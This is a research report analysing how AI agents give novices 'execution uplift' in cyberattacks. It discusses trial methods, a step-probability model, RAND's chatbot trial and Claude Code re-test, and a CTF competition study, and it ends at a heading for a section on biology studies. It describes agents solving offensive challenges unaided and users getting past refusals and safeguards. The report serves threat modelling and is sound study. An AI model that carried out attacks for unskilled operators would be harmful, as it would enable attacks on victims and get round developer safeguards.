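# Novices Directing AI Agents in Attacks: From Knowledge Uplift to Execution Uplift

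## Background: agents, operators and how uplift is measured

An AI agent is an AI model that has access to tools, such as a command line, web browser or online accounts, and takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The operator is the person who sets the goal and runs the agent. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to guide, describes agents at work in research, software engineering and customer service. It also cites security analyses in which AI companies report that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyberattacks.

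Some of those attackers are novices, meaning operators without training in the field the task belongs to. A skilled accountant, for example, is a novice at breaking into networks. A few years ago, such a person could ask a chatbot how an attack works but had to carry it out alone. Now they can hand the job to an AI agent. Researchers use the word "uplift" for the gain in success, speed or quality that a person gets from AI access, compared with the same person working without it. Knowledge uplift comes from the AI's advice, and execution uplift comes from the AI carrying out the steps itself. If more and more uplift comes from execution, the question is how much the operator's own understanding still matters.

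### A chatbot that answers and an agent that acts

A shop owner wants to move her website from one hosting company to another. She asks a chatbot, which tells her to copy the files, export the database, load both onto the new server, change a settings file so that the site finds its database, and then point the domain name at the new address. She does all of this herself. If the site comes up blank after the fourth step, she has to work out which part of what she sees is relevant, copy it into the chat and apply the answer, because the chatbot can't see her screen. She may repeat this a dozen times, and each time her own understanding limits how far she gets.

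With an agent, she gives it access to both hosting accounts and asks for the move in one sentence. The agent copies the files, loads the database, opens the site, gets a blank page, reads the server's error log, corrects the setting and loads the page again. Then it reports that the move is complete. She supplied only the goal, two passwords and the decision to accept the result.

Judging whether to accept the agent's work is harder than it looks. The owner's email may depend on the same domain records as her website. If the agent overwrote those records, the site can look fine while messages stop arriving, and she has no reason to check her email if she doesn't know the two are connected.

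The same model may be used in both cases. Bengio and colleagues use the term scaffolding for the tools and surrounding code that turn a model into an agent. Many arrangements lie in between. For example, an operator can require the agent to ask before every action. The two ends of the range differ in who carries out the steps and who deals with the errors.

### Threat models, script kiddies and the value of skill

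A threat model describes who might cause a harm, the steps they would take, and what currently stops them. For ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) at a small hospital, it would list the likely attackers, the steps from first entry to locking patient records to collecting payment, and obstacles such as up-to-date software, wary staff and offline backups.

Analysts commonly sort attackers by skill. *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, a news article by the journalist David Geer in Communications of the ACM, contrasts novices with advanced persistent threats, which are groups able to stay inside a network for a long time. These groups discover flaws that nobody else knows about or buy information on them, while novices' AI-generated attacks mostly exploit flaws that are already public.

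Sorting attackers by skill is convenient because skill used to predict which steps a person could complete, and it roughly tracked their money, equipment and patience. It also indicated how many potential attackers there were, since unskilled people vastly outnumber skilled ones. As a hypothetical example of why that number matters, if 100 experts attempt an attack and AI raises their success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, there are ten more successful attacks. If 100,000 novices attempt it and their rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, there are 900 more. Whether the novices then do more harm overall depends on the damage per attack, which has historically been low for novices.

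That history is largely the history of the script kiddie, a derogatory term for someone who attacks systems with programs that other people wrote. The term's exact origin is unknown, but TechTarget's *script kiddie* lists early uses of it and related terms from 1993, 1996 and 1998. According to the *script kiddies* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, script kiddies often do not understand the flaw they are exploiting, and the damage is "usually minimal" because security professionals already know most of the tools. A script also does much the same thing every time, so when a target differed from what the script's author had expected, the attack failed and the person running it did not know what to change.

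Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig told Communications of the ACM that the cybercrime groups Lapsus$ and Killnet were successful script kiddies, young or less knowledgeable people who tricked victims into giving access or flooded websites with traffic. Neither method requires much technical understanding. According to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, underground marketplaces now sell pre-packaged AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires.

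The security technologist Bruce Schneier also starts with the script kiddie in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, an essay published on Schneier on Security in July 2026. He contrasts script kiddies with L0pht, a hacker group whose members told a US Senate committee in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier says the claim was partly bravado, but that whatever the group could do depended on its members' skill. He writes that skill and ability meant the same thing for most of history, that computers separated them, and that AI is quickly widening the gap because current models can carry out attacks "with only minimal prompting". He concedes that all of these models do better when skilled people use them, but he does not estimate how much better, which anyone revising a threat model would need to know.

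Schneier also argues that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because the long training that gives them the means to do harm also instils a moral code. The essay gives no data for this, and they could also be rare because people who intend harm seldom complete a decade of study. Either way, the years of training acted as a barrier, and a threat model that relies on that barrier needs revising if an agent gives the same ability to people without the training.

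### Uplift trials

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign participants to groups, called arms, that attempt the same task. One arm gets access to an AI system, while the other, the control arm, typically gets only the ordinary internet. Random assignment tends to even out talent and motivation between the arms, so a gap in results larger than chance would produce comes from the AI access. The task only simulates an attack, since no one can lawfully run a trial of real ones.

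How large a gap would luck produce? Suppose that 30 of 100 people in the AI arm succeed and 20 of 100 in the control arm. The measured uplift is 10 percentage points, but another 200 participants would have given a somewhat different figure. A 95 per cent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Researchers calculate it by a method that, over many repetitions of the trial, would produce a range containing the true effect 95 per cent of the time. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, in arms of n₁ and n₂ people, the usual approximation is:

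(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

In the example this comes to 10 ± 12, or roughly −2 to +22 points. The result is compatible with both a large uplift and no uplift, so reporting it as "no effect" would be wrong. With 400 people in each arm and the same success rates, the interval shrinks to about 4 to 16 points and no longer includes zero.

Trials of this kind are often too small. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper with 33 guidelines for such trials, puts the chance of detecting a moderate effect (0.4 standard deviations) with 30 people per arm at under 20 per cent. That figure is consistent with the threshold the paper recommends for new claims, a p-value below 0.005. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if AI access made no difference. At the conventional threshold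 of 0.05, the chance of detecting the effect is closer to one in three. Small trials that do find an effect also tend to overestimate it.

Keeping the control arm free of AI is also difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, lists several ways participants can be exposed to it. Search engines now include AI, websites publish text written with it, and participants can use commercial chatbots at home. This exposure makes the measured uplift smaller than the true uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends observing participants at all times, for the sake of both safety and the data. It also recommends choosing laboratory equipment to match the threat model, because a novice in a well-stocked laboratory poses a different threat from one in a garage.

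The word "uplift" implies that AI helps, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers the neutral term "treatment effect". The effect can be negative, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which software developers believed AI was making them faster, but it slowed experienced programmers by 19 per cent on complex coding tasks. People's own impressions of how much AI helped them are therefore weak evidence, and a control arm is needed to measure the effect.

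A well-run trial shows that AI access caused a change, but only for the participants, model and task it tested. It cannot show what next year's model would do, and developers release models faster than researchers finish trials. Volunteers also do not closely resemble attackers. People who sign up through online platforms are often unusually comfortable with technology, and none has an attacker's motive to keep going for months.

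### Capability tests and elicitation

Automated capability tests have no human participant. Testers give the model a set of tasks and a program scores the results. In computer security a common format is the capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, an exercise on a deliberately vulnerable system in which the solver proves success by finding a hidden text string. Because a program can easily check the string, testers can run hundreds of attempts overnight and compare models. Human teams compete in similar exercises, so models can also be compared with people. AAP mentions an AI agent that placed in the top 5 per cent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025.

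Unlike capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, real networks contain no planted string to find, and they may have staff who notice an intruder. Test questions also end up in training data, which inflates scores. Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and performance in real settings the "evaluation gap". A CTF score is good evidence of what an agent can do on that kind of problem when its testers set it up, but poor evidence of what any particular person would achieve with the same agent.

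A model's score can depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and retries to bring out its best performance. Extra computing power at the time of use also raises performance. Bengio and colleagues note that results vary so much with the prompt and the choice of test examples that it is difficult to prove a system cannot do something dangerous. A model may fail a test because the tester elicited it poorly. A score under expert elicitation is a minimum for what the model can do with the most skilled users, but it may be far higher than a novice would get from a vague two-sentence prompt.

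### Records of real incidents

Victims, police forces, security firms and AI companies all produce accounts of actual attacks. These accounts show that someone carried out an attack on a live target, with a motive that trial participants lack. AI companies can sometimes add the operator's instructions from their own logs, which are about the best evidence available of how much the operator understood.

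Incident records do not show how many people tried and failed, or whether an attacker would have succeeded without AI. They are also skewed in ways that are hard to correct for. Careless novices may be easier to catch than professionals, which would inflate the novices' share, but many failed attempts by novices go unnoticed. Ersin Uzun of the Rochester Institute of Technology told Communications of the ACM that AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure may already have happened without public disclosure. Bengio and colleagues conclude that, for most AI risks, systematic data on how common and severe the harms are remains limited.

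### Safeguards

Safeguards are measures intended to keep an AI system from causing harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, use filters to block harmful inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts for suspicious use, but users sometimes get past these safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released new models with additional safeguards because the developers' tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

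Schneier expects them to fail in the long term for a different reason. Anyone can run a smaller open model on their own computer, with no filter and no company watching, and he thinks that having commercial models report malicious users to the authorities would gain "a few months at best". He adds that such open models are already as good as the leading commercial ones, though his argument requires only that they be good enough for the attacker's task.

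Safeguards also make capability tests harder to interpret. Testers may switch safeguards off to measure everything a model can do, but a novice with an ordinary account has to deal with them. A score from a model without safeguards applies to a novice only if the novice has an open model of similar capability or can bypass the safeguards on a commercial one.

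## What execution uplift means and how it differs from knowledge uplift

Knowledge uplift is what a person gains from AI advice while still carrying out every step themselves. Execution uplift is what a person gains when an AI system carries out steps itself and deals with whatever goes wrong. The shop owner moving her website got knowledge uplift from the chatbot and execution uplift from the agent.

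A task can involve both kinds of uplift. Even chatbots carried out a few steps, such as writing an email or a short program that the person would otherwise have had to write. *Hacking with AI* (2024), a paper from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab (DFRLab), discussed code and emails of this kind, but found no evidence at the time that language models could complete several phases of an attack without a person.

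An agent also brings knowledge, though the operator may never see it. A trial that compares an agent arm only with a no-AI arm therefore measures the two kinds of uplift together. A third arm, in which participants get advice from the same model but no agent, separates them:

success with agent − success without AI = (success with advice − success without AI) + (success with agent − success with advice)

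The first bracket on the right-hand side is knowledge uplift, and the second is what the agent's execution adds. The second is negative if the agent does the steps worse than a well-advised person would.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a different set of conditions: people alone with ordinary tools, AI alone, and people with AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether participants contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output. If novices with an agent perform the same as the agent alone, their understanding made no difference. But someone still has to instruct the agent in the AI-alone condition, and if the researchers do it, the instructions will reflect their expertise.

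Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as success with AI divided by success without it. If a person could never have done the task alone, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. Their example is a novice who asks a model for a step-by-step guide to making a virus. A guide supplies only knowledge, so the warning is justified only if the novice can follow it.

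### Other uses of the same words

Organisations do not agree on what uplift means. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, have counted any improvement in human performance from AI access as uplift, while the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has tied the term to bad actors and real-world harm. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes uplift as AI making human adversaries more effective, but measures it by running agents on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges with no human adversary taking part.

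*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a RAND trial, uses "execution uplift" in a different sense from this report. The trial gave some participants AI access on a series of security challenges. It distinguishes "onboarding" uplift, meaning help with the first questions that gets a novice started and willing to continue, from an "execution" boost across all the tasks a participant does. Participants used the AI as a chatbot and did the work themselves, so both are mostly knowledge uplift as defined above. The trial's conclusion that novices got more onboarding than execution uplift therefore does not mean that agents fail to help novices.

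### Speed, scale and skill-levelling

An expert who could already break into a network in a week, and now does it in a day, has saved time but gained no new ability. Hack The Box, a company that runs security training and competitions, found a similar pattern in its own data. AI-assisted teams had their largest advantage on medium-difficulty challenges, where their solve rate was 3.89 times that of teams without AI. Among the top 5 per cent of teams, that advantage narrowed to 1.69 times, but those with AI finished challenges three to four times faster. Agents can also speed up work their operators could already do, so to tell whether an agent has given its operator a new ability, you need to know how the operator would have done alone.

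Scale is the number of targets that one operator can attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, model nine kinds of attack and distinguish efficacy uplift (a higher chance that an attack succeeds), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (larger or better-defended victims). They calculate volume uplift by dividing the total number of attempts with AI by the total without it, where each total is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each one makes. If 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year without AI, volume uplift is 2 whether AI doubles each attacker's attempts or brings in another 100 attackers who also make ten each. A threat model about novices therefore needs a separate estimate of the number of attackers, which Murray and colleagues do make.

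Murray and colleagues excluded scenarios they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, before they estimated the effect of AI. Their method therefore cannot show that AI makes such attacks possible. In the scenarios they kept, AI did not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones. However, most of the estimates came from language models playing the part of security experts, and the researchers advise against relying on the exact numbers.

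Skill-levelling is a narrowing of the gap between novices and experts. Chatbots can cause it if novices benefit more from advice, but agents need not, because experts may direct them better. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a Hack The Box competition with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used agents. Among the teams with agents, the experienced ones gained a lot and the less skilled ones did worse. The competition was not a randomised trial, but the result is a reason not to include levelling in the definition of execution uplift.

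### A model with ten steps

Suppose an attack takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. The numbers here are invented. A chatbot gives the right advice at a step 95 per cent of the time. Given the right advice, a novice carries out the step correctly 70 per cent of the time and an expert 95 per cent. The novice's chance of success at each step is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, so the chance of completing all ten is 0.665¹⁰, or about 1.7 per cent. The same calculation for the expert gives 36 per cent.

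An agent that gets each step of a ten-step chain right 90 per cent of the time completes the chain with probability 0.9¹⁰, about 35 per cent, regardless of the operator's skill. If a novice has to do two of the steps with a chatbot's advice, and gets each right 66.5 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 0.9⁸ × 0.665², or 19 per cent.

Measuring uplift also requires a baseline without AI. Suppose a novice working alone knows what to do at half of the steps and an expert at 90 per cent of them, and both are equally skilled at carrying them out.

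| Invented numbers | Novice finishes | Expert finishes |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.003% | 21% |
| Chatbot advice, operator does all ten steps | 1.7% | 36% |
| Agent does eight steps, operator does two with advice | 19% | 35% |
| Agent does all ten steps | 35% | 35% |

Even with perfect advice at every step, this novice's chance of finishing is only 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 per cent, because they still make mistakes in carrying out the advice. Almost all of the novice's gain comes from the agent doing the steps, whereas the agent only saves the expert time.

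An agent can also be useful to novices long before it is useful to experts. It needs a success rate above 66.5 per cent at each step to outperform a novice with a chatbot, and above about 90 per cent to outperform an expert with one. At 80 per cent per step, it would finish 11 per cent of chains, which is about six times the novice's rate but below the expert's. Experts who try an agent and find it worse than their own work may therefore underestimate how much it helps novices.

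Each step the agent leaves to the novice cuts the chance of success by about a quarter, to 26 per cent with one step, 19 per cent with two and 14 per cent with three.

The table also shows that whether chatbot advice levels skill depends on whether you compare ratios or percentage points. The advice shrinks the ratio between expert and novice from several thousand to about 21 but widens the gap from 21 to 34 percentage points, and both figures are accurate.

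### Where the independence assumption fails

The model multiplies ten numbers, which assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same formula, pᴺ for N steps that each succeed with probability p, and calculates that an agent with 99 per cent accuracy at each step has less than an even chance of getting all 69 steps right in a 69-step task. The paper treats the formula only as a baseline, since agents can recover from errors and errors can depend on one another.

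Measured results fall both above and below the baseline. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) compares how often agents complete single segments of a workflow with how often they complete long chains of them. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 per cent of individual segments, which predicts a completion rate of about 35 per cent for chains of 20, but it completed 72.7 per cent. Part of the difference comes from the grading, because a chain can pass even if the agent fails some intermediate checks. The rest is plausibly real competence, since an agent that continues from its own earlier work can notice a mistake and go back to fix it.

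Errors also cluster. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a step in software engineering was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent of the time after a wrong one. In an assessment by language models, 69.5 per cent of the runs with a mistake never recovered to solve the task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a resulting pattern in which runs either go well or go badly wrong, with no reliable way yet to predict which.

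An agent's ability to recover from errors can matter more than its accuracy. If the hypothetical agent noticed and fixed half of its errors, its success rate per step would rise from 90 to 95 per cent, and it would finish 60 per cent of chains instead of 35.

The assumption also fails when people differ in ability. A 70 per cent average could come from a group in which half the novices carry out each step correctly 90 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent. With a chatbot's advice, the first half would finish about 21 per cent of chains and the second almost none, so the group would finish 10 per cent, six times the figure in the table. This error is more serious because people who decide to attempt an attack are unlikely to be average novices.

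The same effect may explain why people's success rates fell more slowly than agents' as tasks got longer. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) reanalyses tests on tasks of varying length, and a constant chance of failure for each minute of work fits the agents' results fairly well. People completed half of the tasks that took about an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would put their success at about 6 per cent on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20 per cent. They may have corrected their earlier mistakes, or the data may have mixed strong and weak performers. The agents tested date from early 2025 or before, and current ones handle far longer tasks.

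Multiplying the probabilities for each step is valid if each one is the chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded, but not if the steps were tested in isolation. Murray and colleagues build their models the valid way, asking experts to estimate the chance of success at each stage of an attack assuming the previous stage worked.

Agents also make it easy to retry. An operator with a 19 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, compared with 8 per cent for the novice with a chatbot. But five attempts on the same target are not independent, because the agent may get stuck at the same place each time and the defenders may notice the first attempt.

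Finally, the model ignores the order of the steps. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic theory of automation, concludes that the gains from automation depend on how tasks are arranged in a workflow as well as on how many AI can do. It builds on the O-ring theory, in which one badly done task can ruin a whole product. A novice who does two steps at the start, such as opening accounts, can repeat them until they work. If the two steps come in the middle, they interrupt the agent, and the novice has to understand enough of its work to take over and hand it back.

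### Hard cases

A novice who uses an agent that an expert configured gets execution uplift, since the system does the steps, but some of that uplift comes from the expert. If the model alone would have an 80 per cent chance of completing each step of a ten-step attack, and the expert's additions raise that to 90, the novice's chance of finishing goes from 11 to 35 per cent. Anthropic has compared models on simulated network attacks with and without a purpose-built toolkit, which is one way to measure the expert's share.

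An expert's work in configuring an agent can be copied, which matters for a threat model because one skilled person can equip thousands of novices, as people who wrote attack scripts did for script kiddies. Unlike those scripts, an agent may adapt to an unexpected target. The novice still depends on an expert, but only once, and may never meet them. Testing a bare model would underestimate what this novice can do, while testing the best available configuration would overestimate what someone without access to it can do.

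When an expert types one line and the agent does everything, this is execution, but the expert may gain only time. A short instruction can also contain a good deal of expertise. A web developer moving the shop owner's site might write "move the site and leave the mail records alone". The shop owner would not think to add the second half. What operators ask for and rule out is therefore better evidence of how much they understood than the number of words they typed.

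Some agents explain each step as they carry it out, and an attentive operator may learn from this, in which case both kinds of uplift are present. Testing whether the operator now does better alone than before can separate them, but results achieved with the agent cannot. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* describes this problem in a harmless setting, security competitions. From 2023, its logs showed participants solving challenges faster and novices taking on categories they had previously failed at. AI is the most plausible explanation for these changes, and in 2026 some participants deployed agents. A solved challenge no longer shows whether the participant learned anything.

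### The argument in four premises

The claim that an operator's own understanding now matters less to whether an attack succeeds can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Difficulty in carrying out attacks, more than ignorance of how they work, has held novices back.
2. Agents can carry out the steps.
3. Agents can do this from a vague goal.
4. Novices can manage whatever the agents leave to them.

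The premise that attacks are hard to carry out even for people who know how explains why agents would change what chatbots had not. If ignorance were the main barrier, good chatbots should already have removed most of it. The premise has some support in biology, where *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that lone actors mainly gain information and troubleshooting help from AI, and that expertise and physical work still constrain them.

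But something else may have held novices back. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, volunteers without AI completed most of the protocol, so neither knowledge nor practical skill was much of a barrier for that protocol. The onboarding effect that Aguirre and colleagues describe suggests that some novices never get started. Most people also have no wish to attack anyone, and no tool changes that. A trial could test whether difficulty held novices back by giving one group complete instructions written by experts and recording where each person stopped and why. If they still failed at the steps themselves, difficulty was the barrier. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly recommends measuring information finding, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately.

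Evidence that agents can carry out the steps is strongest in computer security. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that newer agents could solve the challenges that had defeated most participants in the RAND trial. Earlier the same year, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* had found agents often unable to change course after an error, so this kind of evidence goes out of date within months. The stronger objection is that nobody was defending the targets, and Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests would also show whether an agent's early mistakes give it away, which a CTF score does not measure. The premise that agents can carry out the steps is weaker in biology and chemistry, because much of the work is physical and a software agent cannot do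 it.

The same RAND test supports the premise about vague goals, since the prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity. But a CTF challenge names the target and defines success, so a simple prompt there is not a vague goal. Someone who only wants to make money from a break-in has to choose a victim and a way of getting paid, and decide when to stop. The prompts also came from researchers who knew that the challenges had solutions. To settle the question, a study would need novices to write their own instructions for tasks whose target and method nobody had chosen in advance, and experts to instruct the same agent for comparison.

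Supporters of the argument can point out that the steps the agent hands back are often ordinary chores, such as opening an account or installing a program. Sperisen and colleagues think installation may still daunt some non-technical users, but that this barrier is falling quickly, partly because chatbots can help. The most serious objection is that agents do the steps that are easy for them, so the remaining steps may be the hardest for everybody. In the ten-step model, if the novice had a 30 per cent chance of completing each of the two remaining steps, instead of 66.5 per cent, the chance of finishing would fall from 19 to under 4 per cent.

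Reports from people who use the strongest systems support this. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), testers of the cyber models from Anthropic and OpenAI found that using them effectively may still take considerable human expertise, both to direct the work and to check the results. Hack The Box likewise warns that entry-level users can lack the depth to check AI output or the skill to direct it. Both accounts come from professionals, whose standards a criminal may not need to meet. A security firm needs to know that a finding is real before it tells a client, whereas a criminal with a hundred targets can ignore 90 bad results. Settling the question would require records of complete attempts, from trials that include the non-technical steps or from logs of real incidents, showing what the operator did at each handover and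 how often the attempt ended there.

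## Studies that compare novices using chatbots with agents working alone

In 2026 RAND published two studies that used the same security challenges. The first was a randomised trial in which nearly everyone failed the harder challenges, with or without a chatbot. Four weeks later RAND reported that an AI agent had solved all of them. Together the two studies are the most direct evidence that an attack now requires less understanding from its operator, but they are hard to compare because the model, the interface and the users all differed.

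### RAND's chatbot trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial to find out how much AI helps people who are less skilled than expert attackers. Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, some novices and others with technical backgrounds. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. The other half worked without AI. The CTF challenges covered networks, operating systems and software flaws. They formed three attack chains, each a series of questions leading through a complete simulated attack. Participants had eight hours.

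AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to chain completion rates at any skill level. On the easiest chain, it raised the rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants.

Chance could easily produce figures like these. If half of the participants were novices, each arm would have about 40 of them. If 40 per cent of the novices with AI and 22 per cent of those without it finished the easiest chain, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −2 to +38 points. The gap between the novices' uplift of 18 points and the technical participants' 5 is even less certain, because both figures have their own error. If 60 per cent of an equally large technical group finished with AI and 55 per cent without, the interval for that gap would run from about −16 to +42 points. Aguirre and colleagues call the evidence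 that novices gain more "limited".

The harder chains were uninformative for a different reason. Almost nobody finished them, so the completion rate could not show whether AI brought anyone closer to finishing.

Among people who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times faster than novices without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster with AI. These differences were not significant either, and they compare only the people who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, their slow times would raise the AI group's average, while the control group's average would include only stronger people. The real speedup for novices could be larger than 2.2 times.

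The models also had their safeguards on. Half of the participants with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-up messages. Someone using an unrestricted model would not have lost time to refusals.

### The re-test with Claude Code

Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model fees. The prompts contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process hung. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges, including chains that technical people using a chatbot had failed to solve in eight hours.

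No novice took part in the re-test, so that conclusion is an inference. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear because three explanations are possible.

The models in the agent study were newer and worked through a different interface. A novice chatting with Opus 4.6 might have done much better than one chatting with Opus 4.1, and Claude Code running on Opus 4.1 might have failed. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the research firm Lyptus Research estimated that the length of offensive security task that AI models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The newest models in the two RAND studies came out about six months apart, so at that pace the later ones could handle tasks about twice as long, even with the same interface. To separate the two causes, RAND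 would need results for the older models as agents and the newer models as chatbots.

The researchers, not novices, ran the agent. Their prompts were simple, but they could recognise a hung process and knew to work around it. A novice might have waited for hours or thought the lack of output meant the attack was working.

Sperisen and colleagues also noticed an agent using what a different model had already achieved on a target, which saved it time and money. They treat this as a finding about attacks, because a system only partly cleaned up after a break-in may be cheaper to break into again. But it is a flaw in the comparison with the trial, because at least one run did not start from a clean target and so took less time and money than a fresh attempt would.

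These problems matter less for updating a threat model, which means comparing what a novice could do in 2025 with what a novice can do now. The model and the interface can both change in that comparison. But to tell whether the operator's understanding matters less, we need to know how much of the change came from the agent taking over the steps, and the two RAND studies cannot isolate that effect.

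Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?* describes the security company Forescout's tests of whether a person with limited experience could use AI to find and exploit software flaws, first with chatbots and about a year later with models working as agents. By the second round, some publicly available models could do this without elaborate prompting, but false positives were common and only a few models coped with the harder tasks. The comparison has the same limitation as RAND's, since a year of model development separates the two rounds.

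### A live competition with the same models on both sides

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to holding the model constant. Researchers at William & Mary, a US university, and IBM held a 24-hour CTF on campus and studied 41 of its 95 competitors, most of them undergraduates. Seventeen of the 41 had never entered such a competition. The 17 challenges were new, so no model could have seen their solutions in training. Participants could use a chat assistant with a choice of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and the weaker Haiku 3.5. Meanwhile, the researchers gave the same challenges to four agent systems, each run on all three models, for a total of 12 configurations.

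Before the competition, 80 per cent of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error. In the chat logs, which contain 2,299 messages from 38 people, participants most often pasted in the whole challenge with a short instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, they typically ran it and sent back the output, with a median delay of 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1 per cent of its suggestions. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought these users were passing commands and output between the model and the computer without judging the steps for themselves.

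A person working like this adds little understanding and can also fail to pass on useful information. Expert users passed on error messages, partial results and their own guesses about where the weakness lay. Less knowledgeable users left much of this out, and on hard challenges they kept trying an approach that could not succeed. An agent that runs the commands itself receives all of the output, so nobody has to choose what to pass on.

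Participants who reported more experience with AI succeeded at 62 per cent of the tasks whose outcome the researchers could establish, compared with 27 per cent for those who reported less. The less experienced group also ran into more AI errors, including 91 per cent of all refusals. Among participants who knew little about security but a lot about using AI, 64 per cent reached middling or high scores and 91 per cent solved several challenges. Among those who knew little about either, 85 per cent solved at most one challenge.

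These results are weak evidence that skill with AI can replace skill in security. The groups were tiny, since 64 and 91 per cent are what 7 and 10 people out of 11 would give. Tang and colleagues also measured experience with AI by how many security challenges people had solved with it, so those with high scores had already practised this kind of task. One participant with no security background finished second among those with no experience by asking the assistant to explain things and using the answers in the next request, but said afterwards that the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

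The agents' results depended on both the model and the system around it.

| Challenges solved, out of 17 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Sonnet 4.5 solved between 3 and 12 of the 17 challenges, depending on the system it ran in. The proprietary agent's results varied by the same amount depending on the model. Claude Code running on Opus 4.1, one of the models in RAND's trial, solved 8. The challenges were different from RAND's, but this result suggests that an agent interface would have helped the trial's participants even without a newer model, though it probably would not have solved everything.

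The best agent configuration scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost $96.32 in model fees (the paper elsewhere gives $95.32). Its developers told Tang and colleagues that they only instructed it to solve the challenge. The weaker participants typed roughly the same request into a chat assistant that used the same models, but they solved few challenges or none. Tang and colleagues conclude that people's prompts often limited the results more than the model's reasoning did, and that an agent avoids this problem by writing its own prompts as it works.

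However, the agent's developers had already built their expertise into it by designing it to plan far ahead and use ordinary security tools freely, so the one-line instruction was only the last part of what the agent received. The researchers also wrote six versions of the prompt for Claude Code and reported the best. A novice would not have known which of the 12 configurations to choose, and the median configuration solved three or four challenges.

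Tang and colleagues also provide some evidence of what an expert adds. The proprietary agent's developers retried the five challenges it had failed, this time watching its work and intervening. They solved two more, which raised the score to 5,700 and put the agent in first place overall. In one case, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program in an environment that could not display it. An experienced person told it to examine the code instead, fetched a file that it couldn't download, and later asked it to look at more of the code. The agent did not get another unaided attempt at the five challenges for comparison, but it had already failed them with up to three attempts each, so luck is unlikely to explain both successes.

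### Two biology studies

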